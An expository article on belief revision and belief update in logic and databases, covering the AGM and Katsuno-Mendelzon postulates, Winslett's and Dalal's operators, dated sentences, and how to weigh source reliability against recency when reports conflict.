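# Belief revision and belief update: how a knowledge base should weigh source reliability and recency when reports conflict

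## What happens when a knowledge base is told something it disbelieves

Belief change is the study of how an agent should alter its beliefs when it receives new information, especially information that contradicts what it already believes. The agent may be a person, a robot or a database program. Its knowledge base is the set of sentences it treats as true and reasons from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the subject became a distinct field in the mid-1980s, when programmers' work on databases converged with philosophers' work on rational belief. Its central theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who presented it in a 1985 paper.

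A small case is enough to show the difficulty. The manager of an office building keeps an inventory, which lists a certain table in office 1. A caretaker now reports that the table is in office 2. There are three ways this could have come about:

- The record was wrong. The table stood in office 2 all along and somebody typed the wrong number.
- Somebody moved the table. The record was right when the manager made it and is now out of date.
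- The report is wrong. The caretaker misread a door number, or saw a different table.

An inventory lists a table in office 1, but the caretaker reports that it is in office 2. If somebody moved the table, the inventory should now list office 2, but the manager can still believe that office 1 had a table last month. If the original entry was a typing error, the manager must correct it and also give up that belief, and the other lines that the same person typed that day look doubtful. If the caretaker is mistaken, the inventory stays as it is, and the manager may trust the caretaker a little less.

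### Worlds and belief states

In logic, a basic sentence is either true or false and is not built from simpler sentences. The example here uses two, *p* ("the table is in office 1") and *q* ("the table is in office 2"). A world assigns true or false to every basic sentence, so these two give four worlds.

| World | *p* | *q* | Where the table is |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | true | false | office 1 |
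| W2 | false | true | office 2 |
| W3 | false | false | somewhere else |
| W4 | true | true | both offices at once |

W4 is logically possible, although it looks like a mistake, because nothing in the form of *p* and *q* stops both from being true. A table can be in only one place at a time, but the manager has to add that fact to the knowledge base as a further sentence, "the table is not in both offices". Each new basic sentence doubles the number of worlds, so twenty of them give more than a million.

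A belief state is the set of worlds the agent considers possible. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, describes it as the narrowest set in which the agent is certain to find the actual world, so an agent with a smaller set believes more. A manager who knows only that the table is not in both offices has the belief state {W1, W2, W3}, and reading the inventory narrows it to {W1}.

A sentence is a logical consequence of others if it is true in every world where those others are all true. The manager's two sentences, that the table is in office 1 and that it is not in both offices, have the consequence that it is not in office 2. The caretaker's report contradicts this consequence, although nobody typed it into the inventory. Real agents do not draw every consequence of what they believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Isaac Levi answered this objection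 by saying that the theory describes what an agent is committed to believing, which is more than it has actually thought of.

When a report is consistent with the belief state, the agent only has to remove the worlds in which the report is false. For example, if the manager has not yet seen the inventory and learns that the table is not in office 2, {W1, W2, W3} shrinks to {W1, W3}. The caretaker's report is inconsistent with the manager's belief state. That state is {W1}, and *q* is true only in W2 and W4, so removing worlds would leave none. An empty belief state is useless, because in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. The agent must build its new belief state from worlds outside the old one, and it needs some way of choosing them.

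### Why logic alone cannot choose, and what an order of worlds adds

The inventory line *p*, the rule against being in both offices, and the report *q* can't all be true, though any two of them are consistent. Dropping the inventory line leads to W2, dropping the rule leads to W4, and refusing the report leaves the manager in W1. All three results are consistent, so logic, which tests only for consistency, can't decide between them.

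Gärdenfors illustrates this with a database of four sentences: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white. If the bird turns out to be black, at least one of the four has to go, but their logical form does not determine which. Logic also does not determine whether an agent that gives up the sentence about European swans should keep any of its weaker consequences, such as "all European swans except the one in the trap are white" or "all European swans except some of the Swedish ones are white".

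The agent could change its beliefs as little as possible by moving to the nearest world in which the report is true. The distance between two worlds is the number of basic sentences on which they differ, so W1 is at distance 1 from W3 and W4 and distance 2 from W2. This measure is associated with the method in Dalal (1988), which defined revision purely in terms of the worlds of a knowledge base.

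The report is true in W2, at distance 2, and in W4, at distance 1, so a naive count selects W4, where the table absurdly stands in both offices. The count gives the rule that a table can't be in two offices at once no more weight than a single line in an inventory. The usual repair is to make the rule an integrity constraint, a sentence that no report may overturn. This eliminates W4 and leaves only W2, but it requires someone to decide that the rule should be protected.

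A plausibility order makes such decisions explicit for every world at once. It ranks the worlds from most to least plausible. Konieczny, in *Dynamics of Beliefs*, gives the conditions on it: the worlds in the current belief state share the top rank, every other world ranks below them, and two knowledge bases with the same content get the same order however their sentences are worded. Revision by a report then has a short definition:

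new belief state = the most plausible worlds among those in which the report is true.

The manager might rank W1 first, then W2, W3 and W4. The caretaker's report rules out W1 and W3, so the manager chooses W2 over W4. If the caretaker had said only that the table was not in office 1, W2 and W3 would have remained, and the manager would still have chosen W2. A manager who knows that tables from office 1 usually end up in storage would rank W3 above W2 and choose W3 given those same words. The computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proved that, when the number of basic sentences is finite, orders of this kind produce exactly the revision methods that meet the AGM postulates, the theory's requirements for rational revision.

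A plausibility order contains information that the belief state lacks. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs, while Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. Their belief states contain the same single world. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her to vote against it. Abe therefore ranks "no party support, Smith in favour" above "no party support, Smith against", and Bob ranks them the other way round. Counting differences would always produce Abe's ranking, because his new world differs from the old one on one basic sentence and Bob's differs on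 two. Distance is therefore often a poor way to build a plausibility order.

AGM needs such an order but gives limited guidance on how to obtain it from users, data or experts, as Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of the field written with implementation in mind. The order also leaves two of the manager's questions open. The first is whether the report is true. The definition above assumes that it is, because it considers only worlds in which the report holds. Logicians call this requirement the success postulate, and *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) is a recent example of work that finds it too demanding in some cases. The second question is whether the record was wrong from the start or somebody has moved the table since, which choosing W2 does not settle.

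### Two dates and a source

To tell an error from a move, a knowledge base needs two dates for each entry. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) defines a fact's valid time as the time when the fact is true in the reality that the database models. Users normally supply it. Transaction time is the period during which the database holds the fact as current. The system supplies this period, which cannot extend into the future, and nobody can change it afterwards. The recording time is the start of this period, when the report enters the knowledge base.

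Suppose the manager's inventory of 1 March lists the table in office 1, and the caretaker's report of 10 March puts it in office 2. If the caretaker means that the table was already in office 2 on 1 March, the two entries have the same valid time and at least one of them is false. If the caretaker means that it is there on 10 March, the entries can both be true, because the table may have been moved between the two dates. The report then conflicts only with the unrecorded assumption that the table stayed where it was. A knowledge base that stores sentences without dates cannot distinguish these cases.

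The order in which reports arrive is also a poor guide to the order of events. A note about 5 March may turn up on 12 March, after the caretaker's report. It is then the last of the three entries to be recorded, but it concerns an earlier day than the caretaker's sighting.

United States Treasury statistics contain a case of one valid time with two recording times. The September 2013 *Treasury Bulletin* printed figures for "Liabilities to Foreigners" in March, May and June of that year, and the December issue printed revised figures for the same months. The revision was a correction, because nothing that happened between September and December could change what the liabilities had been in those earlier months. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test of how well AI agents answer questions from such documents, reproduces the two sets side by side. The agents often settled on the first plausible figure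 they found, even when explicitly told to use the most recently published one.

Neither date measures source reliability, which is how far a source's reports can be trusted to be true. Reliability can be expressed as a grade, a probability or a list of topics that the source knows about. In the Treasury case the later figure deserves preference because early figures in the bulletins can be preliminary estimates, which the Treasury revises as more accounting information comes in. The later date is a sign of better evidence there, but a later report can easily rest on worse evidence. If the manager scanned the table's barcode in office 1 on 1 March, and the caretaker says from memory on 10 March that the table was in office 2 on 1 March, the later entry is weaker.

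### The two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether correcting an error and recording a change need different operations. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* that they do. On their account, revision adds new information about a world that has stayed the same, while update brings the knowledge base into line with a world that has changed, as when an employer raises Joe's salary by 5%. They held that the AGM postulates need drastic modification to fit update.

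When the manager knows the table is in office 1, the difference is hard to see because a correction and a move both end in W2. The difference appears when the manager knows the table is in one of the two offices but does not know which, so the belief state is {W1, W2}. Suppose the manager then learns that there is no table in office 2.

If nothing has moved, the manager revises by striking out W2 and concludes that the table is in office 1. If the news is instead that movers have just cleared office 2, the manager should treat each world separately. If W1 was the actual world, the movers found nothing and W1 still holds. If W2 was the actual world, the table has gone, and the nearest world without a table in office 2 is W3, at distance 1, whereas W1 is at distance 2. The result is {W1, W3}, so the table is in office 1 or somewhere else. The two conclusions differ even though the manager started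 with the same beliefs and received the same sentence. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) works through a similar case, with a basket that holds either an apple or a banana.

Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, accept that revision and update behave differently but think the contrast between static and changing worlds is somewhat misleading. They argue that revision requires sentences to keep their truth values. "The table is in office 2" can become false when someone moves the table, but adding a date, as in "The table is in office 2 on 10 March", fixes the sentence's truth value. If every sentence is dated, revision might be able to handle the cases that call for update as well.

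The other dispute is whether recency or reliability should decide a conflict between reports. Much of the literature on iterated revision, where reports come one after another, lets the latest report win. Konieczny observes that revision assumes the new information is more reliable than the old, and that several papers on iterated revision do not seem to distinguish increasingly recent information from increasingly reliable information. Delgrande, Dubois and Lang go further in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, arguing that if the world is static, there is no reason to give newer reports priority, and the agent should combine all reports according to their reliability. The obvious reply is that the world can change. Even an excellent report of a table's location becomes outdated if someone moves the table, so a mediocre report from this morning may be a better guide to where it is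 now.

Designers of memory for AI agents face the same choice. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compares a memory that keeps only the newest value with one that weighs each claim by the reliability of its source. When every claim carried the same reliability, the reliability-weighted memory did slightly worse than overwriting. It did far better once the reliabilities reflected how trustworthy the sources were.

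## The view that revision and update are two different operations

Philosophers developed the AGM theory with science in mind. As Friedman and Halpern point out, scientists who revise a theory of physical laws can assume that the laws stay the same while they experiment. People who maintain databases cannot assume this, because many of their entries record something that has just changed. The idea that such entries need a separate operation came from database research.

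In 1985 Arthur Keller and Marianne Winslett, computer scientists studying databases with missing information, distinguished between learning more about a situation and recording a change in it. Aravanis (2021), in *Relevance in Belief Update*, credits them with noticing belief update first, and Katsuno and Mendelzon with formalizing it.

Winslett, in *Is Belief Revision Harder Than You Thought?*, explained why ruling out possibilities is not enough when the world changes. Hector Levesque's earlier TELL operation could only eliminate worlds from a belief state. If an agent believes block A is on block B and then sees a robot arm take it off, TELL does not help, because A is on B in every world the agent considers possible. Winslett's solution was to imagine a separate, complete database for each of those worlds. The agent enters the news in every database, and the resulting databases together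 form the new belief state. Winslett (1990), in *Model-based semantics for updates*, calls this the natural definition but adds that storing so many databases would usually be impractical, so a program needs a more compact representation.

Changing as few sentences as possible in a knowledge base can also be a poor way to represent a small change in the world. Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, made this point against a method by Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith, which keeps as many old sentences as are consistent with the new one. In Winslett's example, Aunt Agatha asks a robot to put the television on one of two ventilation ducts, and the knowledge base gains the sentence "the television is on duct 1 or duct 2". She then asks the robot to put it on duct 1, and later to take it off duct 1. The original sentence is consistent with each new entry,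 so the method keeps it, and the knowledge base then implies that the television is on duct 2, although it could be anywhere except duct 1.

Dalal's *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, published in the same year, instead suggested that databases should treat an update as a revision. Katsuno and Mendelzon took the opposite view in a 1991 paper, republished as a book chapter in 1992, arguing that no single set of postulates suits every application. Their distinction soon became standard. Sombé's *A glance at revision and updating in knowledge bases* (1994) already assigned the AGM postulates to a static world and Katsuno and Mendelzon's to an evolving one. *A Brief History of Updates of Answer-Set Programs* (2021) still treats the two operations as closely related but different.

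### The postulates for revision

Katsuno and Mendelzon allow only finitely many basic sentences, so one sentence can express everything in a knowledge base. Let K and L be knowledge bases written in this way, and let A and B be reports. The sign ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". X ⊨ Y means Y follows logically from X, and X ≡ Y means X and Y are true in exactly the same worlds. K ∘ A is the result of revising K by A.

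| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | K ∘ A ⊨ A | The agent believes the report afterwards. |
| R2 | If K ∧ A is consistent, then K ∘ A ≡ K ∧ A | If the report fits the old beliefs, the agent adds it and gives nothing up. |
| R3 | If A is consistent, then K ∘ A is consistent | A consistent report leads to consistent beliefs, even if the old beliefs were inconsistent. |
| R4 | If K ≡ L and A ≡ B, then K ∘ A ≡ L ∘ B | Only the content of beliefs and reports matters, and their wording makes no difference. |
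| R5 | (K ∘ A) ∧ B ⊨ K ∘ (A ∧ B) | An agent that revises by A and then adds B believes everything it would believe after revising by "A and B". |
| R6 | If (K ∘ A) ∧ B is consistent, then K ∘ (A ∧ B) ⊨ (K ∘ A) ∧ B | If B fits the result of revising by A, revising by "A and B" gives every belief that revising by A and then adding B gives. |

Friedman and Halpern list the eight original AGM postulates, which describe beliefs as a set of sentences that contains all its own consequences. The six postulates above have the same content. There are two fewer because R2 combines two of the original eight, and another only requires the result to be such a set, which is automatic when a single sentence represents the beliefs.

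R1 is the success postulate. R5 and R6 require related revisions to rank the possibilities in the same way. Suppose the manager learns that the table is not in office 1 and concludes that it is in office 2 or in storage. If the news had been "not in office 1 and not in storage", the manager should have concluded that it is in office 2. A manager who chose the canteen instead would have changed the ranking for no reason.

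Dalal notes that an agent could satisfy these requirements by throwing away all its old beliefs whenever a report contradicted any of them. Dalal's own operator keeps far more. The agent starts with the set of worlds in its belief state. If the report is true in none of them, the agent adds every world that differs from one already in the set on a single basic sentence, and repeats this until the report is true in at least one world. It then keeps only the worlds in the set where the report is true. The number of times the agent adds worlds is the smallest number of basic sentences on which it has to change its mind. Dalal proved that this operator satisfies the AGM postulates.

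### The postulates for update

K ⋄ A is the result of updating K by A. The postulates below use Lang's compact notation from *Belief Update Revisited*, with the letters changed to match those above.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | K ⋄ A ⊨ A | The agent believes the report afterwards. |
| U2 | If K ⊨ A, then K ⋄ A ≡ K | A report that the agent already believes changes nothing. |
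| U3 | If K and A are both consistent, then K ⋄ A is consistent | Consistent beliefs and a consistent report lead to consistent beliefs. |
| U4 | If K ≡ L and A ≡ B, then K ⋄ A ≡ L ⋄ B | Only content matters, and wording makes no difference. |
| U5 | (K ⋄ A) ∧ B ⊨ K ⋄ (A ∧ B) | An agent that updates by A and then adds B believes everything it would believe after updating by "A and B". |
| U6 | If K ⋄ A ⊨ B and K ⋄ B ⊨ A, then K ⋄ A ≡ K ⋄ B | If each of two reports would make the agent believe the other, both lead to the same beliefs. |
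| U7 | If K is true in exactly one world, then (K ⋄ A) ∧ (K ⋄ B) ⊨ K ⋄ (A ∨ B) | For an agent with only one possible world, any world that could result from A and also from B could result from "A or B". |
| U8 | (K ∨ L) ⋄ A ≡ (K ⋄ A) ∨ (L ⋄ A) | An agent that is unsure whether K or L holds can update each separately and pool the results. |

U1, U4 and U5 have exact counterparts among the revision postulates. U2 is weaker than R2. An agent that follows R2 simply adds any report that is consistent with its beliefs, whereas U2 covers only reports that the agent already believes. If the manager thinks the table might be in office 2 but isn't sure, the report "the table is in office 2" falls under R2 but not U2.

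U3 is also weaker than R3. No possible world satisfies an inconsistent knowledge base, so an update has no worlds to change and the result stays inconsistent. A revision can restore consistency because the agent can choose worlds that were never in its belief state. This difference fits the purposes of the two operations, since contradictory records contain a mistake that a later change in the world does not correct.

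### One order for the belief state, or one for each world

Katsuno and Mendelzon proved a theorem about each set of postulates. For revision, they showed that an operator satisfies R1 to R6 exactly when it gives each knowledge base a single plausibility order and selects the most plausible worlds where the report is true. The order is total, so for any two worlds, either one is more plausible or they are tied.

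Update needs a separate order for every world. An operator satisfies U1 to U8 exactly when each world *w* has an order with *w* alone at the top, and

worlds of K ⋄ A = the worlds nearest to *w* where A is true, found for each world *w* of K and pooled.

These orders may be partial, so there can be two worlds of which neither is nearer to *w* and which are not tied either.

The rules show where R2 and U2 come from. If A is true in some of K's worlds, those worlds are at the top of K's order, so revision selects them and drops the rest. In update, if A is already true in *w*, then *w* is its own nearest world and is kept. If A is false in *w*, the agent moves *w* to the nearest world where A is true instead of dropping *w*.

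U8 is what forces this treatment of each world by itself. Since the number of worlds is finite, K is equivalent to a list of complete descriptions joined by "or", one for each of its worlds:

K ≡ *w*₁ ∨ *w*₂ ∨ … ∨ *w*ₙ.

Applying U8 repeatedly gives

K ⋄ A ≡ (*w*₁ ⋄ A) ∨ (*w*₂ ⋄ A) ∨ … ∨ (*w*ₙ ⋄ A).

This is Winslett's rule of entering the news in every candidate database and collecting the results.

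If the belief state contains just one world, there is nothing to pool. Aravanis observes that revision and update then agree on every report if and only if they use the same order, but often they should use different ones. In Lang's account, a world is near for update if it is easy to reach from the present one, whereas nearness in revision concerns what the agent finds plausible. Suppose the manager is sure that the table is in office 1 and then learns that it isn't. If the clerk who typed the inventory tends to confuse 1 with 7, the best correction is office 7. If the porters have been clearing office 1, they probably carried the table next door to office 2. The manager may therefore need different orders for revision and update even with no initial uncertainty.

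### The book and the magazine

Katsuno and Mendelzon's best-known example is a room containing a book and a magazine. Somebody looking in from the door can see that exactly one of them is on the floor, but the light is too poor to tell which. There are four worlds, named for what is on the floor: "book only", "magazine only", "both" and "neither". The belief state is {book only, magazine only}. The report is that the book is on the floor, which is true in "book only" and "both".

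Dalal's operator keeps the worlds in the belief state where the report is true, and uses other worlds only if there are none. Here the only such world is "book only", so the result is {book only}, and the agent concludes that the magazine is not on the floor. Every operator that satisfies R2 gives the same result, because the report is consistent with the agent's beliefs.

Winslett's possible models approach handles each world separately. For each one, the candidates are the worlds where the report is true, and the method lists the basic sentences whose truth values would have to change to reach each candidate. It rejects a candidate if another requires only some of the same changes.

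| Starting world | Candidate | What changes | Does Winslett's method keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| book only | book only | nothing | yes |
| book only | both | the magazine | no |
| magazine only | both | the book | yes |
| magazine only | book only | the book and the magazine | no |

The pooled result is {book only, both}. The agent knows that the book is on the floor and has no opinion about the magazine.

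Each answer is right in a different situation. If somebody switches on the light and sees that the object on the floor is the book, nothing has moved, so "magazine only" was never the actual world and the agent can rule it out. This is why revision only adds information when a report fits the existing beliefs. If instead the light stays off and a robot is sent in to make sure that the book is on the floor, "magazine only" may well have been the actual world until the robot arrived. If so, the robot put the book down beside the magazine, and the revised belief would require the magazine to have left the floor by itself. Lang interprets every update as an order to "make A true", given to a robot that sees the real state of the world but does not report back.

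The agent starts with the same beliefs and receives the same sentence in both stories, so somebody has to record whether the report describes what was already there or the result of a change.

The two methods would give different answers here even if both measured change by counting. Dalal counts changed sentences and Winslett compares sets of them, but counting separately from each world would also take "magazine only" to "both", at distance 1, rather than to "book only", at distance 2. Kenneth Forbus proposed an update operator that counts this way in 1989. The two measures do give different results in other cases. Suppose the book, the magazine and a newspaper are all on the floor, and the robot has to make sure that either the book is off the floor or the other two are. Counting selects the world where only the book has moved. Winslett's method also keeps the world where the magazine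 and the newspaper have moved, because those two changes do not include moving the book.

Revision and update can also disagree when the report contradicts the old beliefs. Suppose the agent knows that the magazine is not on the floor and that exactly one of the book and the newspaper is. It then learns that the book and the magazine are both on the floor. If the book was already on the floor, the report requires one change, to the magazine. If the newspaper was on the floor instead, the report requires two changes, to the book and the magazine. Dalal's operator keeps only the result that needs one change, so the agent concludes that the newspaper is not on the floor. Winslett's method keeps the result from each starting world, so the agent does not know whether the newspaper is on the floor.

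A program can reach the update answer without listing worlds. Winslett's 1986 algorithm renames the old version of whatever the report is about. The agent's belief becomes "exactly one of these is true: the book *was* on the floor, the magazine is on the floor", and the algorithm adds "the book is on the floor". These sentences don't settle whether the magazine is on the floor. Users never see the renamed sentence. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, whereas Dalal's method must test consistency at every round, and no known algorithm does that quickly in all cases. The comparison is not quite fair, because Winslett's 1986 rule for changing a world is looser than the possible models approach of 1988.

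### No operator can do both jobs

No operator satisfies the important postulates on both lists, as the example of the book and the magazine shows. Suppose an operator satisfies R2, U3 and U8, and the report is "the book is on the floor".

1. Start from {book only, magazine only}. By R2 the result is {book only}. By U8 this result pools what each of the two worlds leads to, so "magazine only" by itself can lead to nothing except "book only".
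2. Start from {both, magazine only}, the beliefs of an agent that is sure about the magazine and unsure about the book. By R2 the result is {both}, so "magazine only" by itself can lead to nothing except "both".
3. "Magazine only" therefore leads to no world at all, which violates U3.

Aravanis constructs an update operator that satisfies all of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates but still gives the same answer as revision in the original example. Starting from "magazine only", it ranks "book only" as nearer than "both", as if putting the book on the floor removed the magazine. The postulates permit this because they require only that each world is nearest to itself, so the other worlds can be ranked in any way.

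This is a weakness, since the example was meant to show what update is good for. Aravanis keeps the postulates and adds another, based on Rohit Parikh's proposal for revision. The new postulate requires an update to leave unchanged every belief unrelated to the report. In terms of worlds, one world must be nearer than another if reaching it requires only some of the changes needed to reach the other. "Both" differs from "magazine only" only on the book, while "book only" differs on the book and the magazine, so "both" must be nearer. Aravanis proves that every update operator that meets this extra condition leaves the magazine's position open in the example. Winslett's possible models approach already did so in 1988.

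### Which update postulates to keep

Herzig and Rifi (1999), in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, tested ten update operators from the literature against postulates U1 to U8. Most of the operators violated most of the postulates. Herzig and Rifi mainly blamed the postulates, arguing that all but one of those violated were undesirable. They found only two of the ten operators satisfactory.

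Lang's summary of the criticism treats U1, U3 and U8 as uncontroversial, and U4 too, to a lesser extent. U5, U6 and U7 are much more controversial because they belong to one way of updating, in which the agent replaces each world with the most similar one where the report holds. Lang adds that this approach is known to give several counterintuitive results.

In Winslett's living room example, the television is on duct 1, the bird cage is on duct 2, and the newspaper and a magazine are on the floor. The room is stuffy because both ducts are blocked. When the robot moves the television to the floor, we expect duct 1 to open and the room to stop being stuffy. Winslett's method also allows the newspaper to fly onto duct 1. This changes the newspaper's position but keeps the duct blocked and the room stuffy. Neither set of changes contains the other, so both results are allowed. The method produces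 six possible results in all, including some in which the bird cage changes ducts. To rule out the others, Winslett gives priority to keeping objects where they are, which leaves only the expected result. This works, but somebody has to supply that priority, which is knowledge about living rooms.

Reports containing "or" cause a different problem. Suppose neither the book nor the magazine is on the floor, and then a gust of wind blows at least one of them down. Winslett's 1988 method leaves two possibilities, that only the book fell or that only the magazine did, because both falling involves more change than either falling alone. The agent becomes certain that only one fell, although the report allowed for both. Herzig and Rifi argue that an update should not turn "or" into "one or the other but not both", and that this is a further reason to reject two of the postulates.

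Dalal regarded the same behaviour as a strength. If an agent believes two things and learns that they aren't both true, Dalal's operator concludes that exactly one is false, and so preserves more of the agent's beliefs than methods that allow both to be false. That is reasonable for a correction if errors are rare and independent, since two errors are then less likely than one. It is much less reasonable for a change caused by the wind, which can move two things at once. Minimal change is easier to defend in revision than in update, which is a reason to keep the two operations separate.

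A defender of U1 to U8 can answer that the postulates do not force this result. Starting from "neither", an order may put "book only", "magazine only" and "both" at the same distance, and the update then keeps all three. But Aravanis's extra condition rules out that order, because moving the book alone is part of moving both. The condition that fixes the original example therefore makes the problem with "or" unavoidable. The reply also fails if the book was on the floor before the wind blew. The agent then already believes "the book or the magazine is on the floor", so by U2 the report changes nothing, even though the wind may have moved the magazine.

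Tossing a coin is a simpler example of what is wrong with U2. Lang proves that an update satisfying U1 to U8 can represent an action only if the action is possible in every world and doing it a second time would change nothing. Putting a book on the floor meets both conditions, but tossing a coin fails the second, because another toss may turn the coin over. The natural report of a toss is "the coin shows heads or it doesn't", which everybody already believes. U2 says that updating on something already believed changes nothing, so a coin that showed heads before the toss still shows heads after it.

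Winslett's 1986 operator could represent the toss because it treats every basic sentence that a report mentions as open to change. The report "heads or not heads" therefore makes the coin's face unknown, while another trivially true report that doesn't mention the coin has no effect on it. The two reports are logically equivalent, so the operator violates U4 as well as U2. *The PMA and Relativizing Change for Action Update* describes a compromise, a modified possible models approach that exempts selected basic sentences from minimal change. It first removes redundant basic sentences from the report, so that mentioning something needlessly does not put it in doubt.

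The best defence of U2 limits it to one common kind of change, since it is a poor requirement for all changes. Lang calls an operator that satisfies U2 "inertial". Such an operator suits a robot that changes nothing if its instructions are already fulfilled. It also suits many database entries. If a clerk enters that Joe works in the sales department and the database already lists him there, nothing should change.

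The case for two operations does not depend on how these arguments turn out, because the proof that no operator can do both jobs uses only U3 and U8 from the update list, and Herzig and Rifi accept both. Herzig, in *Belief change operations*, wrote Winslett's update and Dalal's revision in the same logic, but they are different programs, so sharing a formal language does not make them one operation. The proof relies mainly on U8, and Lang objects that U8 prevents an agent from using a later observation to learn about the past.

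## The view that update is revision with dated sentences

The proof that no operator can do both revision and update uses sentences without dates, such as "the book is on the floor". Friedman and Halpern argue that revision requires only that the truth values of sentences stay fixed, as with "the block is on the table at time 0", and they point out that Bayesian reasoning with probabilities makes a similar assumption. If they are right, a knowledge base that dates its sentences may not need update.

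### Histories in place of worlds

Friedman and Halpern built a single model that covers both operations. It replaces worlds with histories. A history is a complete account of one way things could go, giving the actual world at each moment and what the agent observes then. Beliefs change as follows:

1. Before observing anything, the agent ranks the histories by plausibility. This ranking is its prior.
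2. After each observation, the agent discards the histories in which it would not have made that observation at that time. The remaining histories keep their relative order. This step is conditioning, and it resembles conditioning on evidence in probability theory.
3. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible histories that remain.

The agent always knows the time and never forgets an observation. Observations are always true, which is a simple way to guarantee that the agent believes them.

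In one of their examples, an agent tests a circuit by setting the inputs and reading the outputs, and tries to work out which components are faulty. Under its prior, histories with fewer faults are more plausible. Suppose the readings so far could come from a fault in component 1, a fault in component 3, or faults in both 2 and 7. The agent then believes that either 1 or 3 is faulty, but not both. If the next test rules out component 3, the agent settles on component 1. If the test rules out both single-fault explanations, the agent moves to the smallest sets of faults that fit every test so far, which might be 2 and 7 together.

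This is how revision behaves, even though the circuit is not static. The signals on its lines change from test to test, and only the faults, which the agent's beliefs are about, stay the same.

### The prior for revision and the prior for update

To get revision, Friedman and Halpern require that no basic sentence changes its truth value within a history. The prior must be a total order, and every consistent sentence must be true in some history that the agent does not dismiss completely. They proved that priors of this kind can reproduce every AGM revision of a consistent set of beliefs. The AGM postulates also require an agent to recover from inconsistent beliefs, but in this model an agent with inconsistent beliefs has discarded every history and has none left to rank. Friedman and Halpern consider this requirement a defect in the postulates.

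To get update, they let basic sentences change and allow every sequence of worlds. The prior depends on a distance d(*w*, *v*), which measures how large a change it takes to get from world *w* to world *v*. The history *w*₀, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ is more plausible than *v*₀, *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ exactly when there is a time *j* such that

the two histories are the same up to and including time *j*, and d(*w*ⱼ, *w*ⱼ₊₁) < d(*w*ⱼ, *v*ⱼ₊₁).

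The agent compares histories at the first step where they differ and prefers the one with the smaller change there, whatever happens later. Dictionaries order words similarly, by the first letter that differs. An operator satisfies postulates U1 to U8 exactly when a prior that ranks histories this way produces it, and this equivalence holds for any number of successive updates.

The book and magazine example illustrates the two priors. At time 1 the agent knows that exactly one of the two items is on the floor, and at time 2 it learns that the book is on the floor.

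| World at time 1 | World at time 2 | With the prior for revision | With the prior for update |
|---|---|---|---|
| book only | book only | kept | kept |
| book only | both | impossible | dropped, because the magazine need not have moved |
| magazine only | both | impossible | kept |
| magazine only | book only | impossible | dropped, because the magazine need not have moved |

The agent conditions in both cases, so the different results come entirely from what it assumed beforehand about how the world can change.

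Both priors also require that an observation tell the agent only that the observed sentence is true, a condition Friedman and Halpern find unreasonable in most domains. Suppose an agent is usually outdoors and rarely in the basement, but its children often leave the basement light on. The light being on is then no reason to think that the agent is in the basement, but the agent's seeing that it is on is an excellent reason. Neither revision nor update can use this difference.

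### What dating the sentences achieves

Friedman and Halpern then take any system that performs update and replace each basic sentence *p* with a family of dated ones: "*p* at time 0", "*p* at time 1" and so on. This changes only the language, not the events or their plausibility. They prove that the new system meets all their conditions for revision except two. The prior might not be a total order, and some observations never occur, because an agent at time 1 does not observe facts about time 2.

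They consider neither gap serious. Katsuno and Mendelzon, among others, had already studied versions of revision that use partial orders. One can also easily add histories that contain the missing observations, and doing so doesn't change what the agent believes after the observations it could already make.

The missing total order matters more than this suggests. Suppose the agent in the last example did rank all the histories in a total order. Before the news at time 2, it expects that nothing has moved, so the most plausible histories end in "book only" or "magazine only", and every history that ends in "both" ranks below them. When the agent learns that the book is on the floor at time 2, the best histories ending in "book only" remain and still rank above all those ending in "both". The agent concludes that the magazine is not on the floor, as it would under revision.

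The prior for update avoids this conclusion because it does not rank histories that start in different worlds against each other, so later news cannot make one starting world more credible than another. An agent with dated sentences and a total order does use later news this way, and here it concludes that the book was on the floor from the start. That is correct if somebody has looked into the room. If a robot has just put the book there, the knowledge base also needs a sentence recording the robot's orders.

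### Observations that update cannot use

Lang gives two examples in which the agent should learn about the past. In one, Alice heads the computer science laboratory and Bob heads the mathematics laboratory on Monday. Laboratory heads tend to keep their positions for a long time. On Tuesday the agent learns that either Alice or Bob has resigned, but not which. On Wednesday it learns that Charles now heads the mathematics laboratory, so Bob does not.

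Let A1 mean that Alice heads her laboratory on day 1 (Monday), B2 that Bob heads his on day 2, and so on.

| Day | What the agent learns | What it believes after revision with dated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | A1 and B1 | A1 and B1, and it expects A2, B2, A3 and B3 |
| Tuesday | A2 and B2 are not both true | A1 and B1, exactly one of A2 and B2, and exactly one of A3 and B3 |
| Wednesday | B3 is false | A1, A2 and A3, and B1 but neither B2 nor B3 |

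If Bob resigned on Tuesday, one departure explains everything. If Alice resigned, Bob must also have left by Wednesday, which makes two departures. An agent that assumes as little change as possible therefore concludes that Bob resigned and Alice is still in her post.

An agent using update gets Tuesday right, but only because it began with a single possible world. By Wednesday it has two. In one, Alice is still head of her laboratory, and the news about Charles doesn't change that. In the other, Alice has resigned and Bob is still in his post, so Charles replaces Bob. The agent pools the two results and no longer has any opinion about Alice. This would be the right conclusion if the university had decided on Wednesday to install Charles, whoever held the post.

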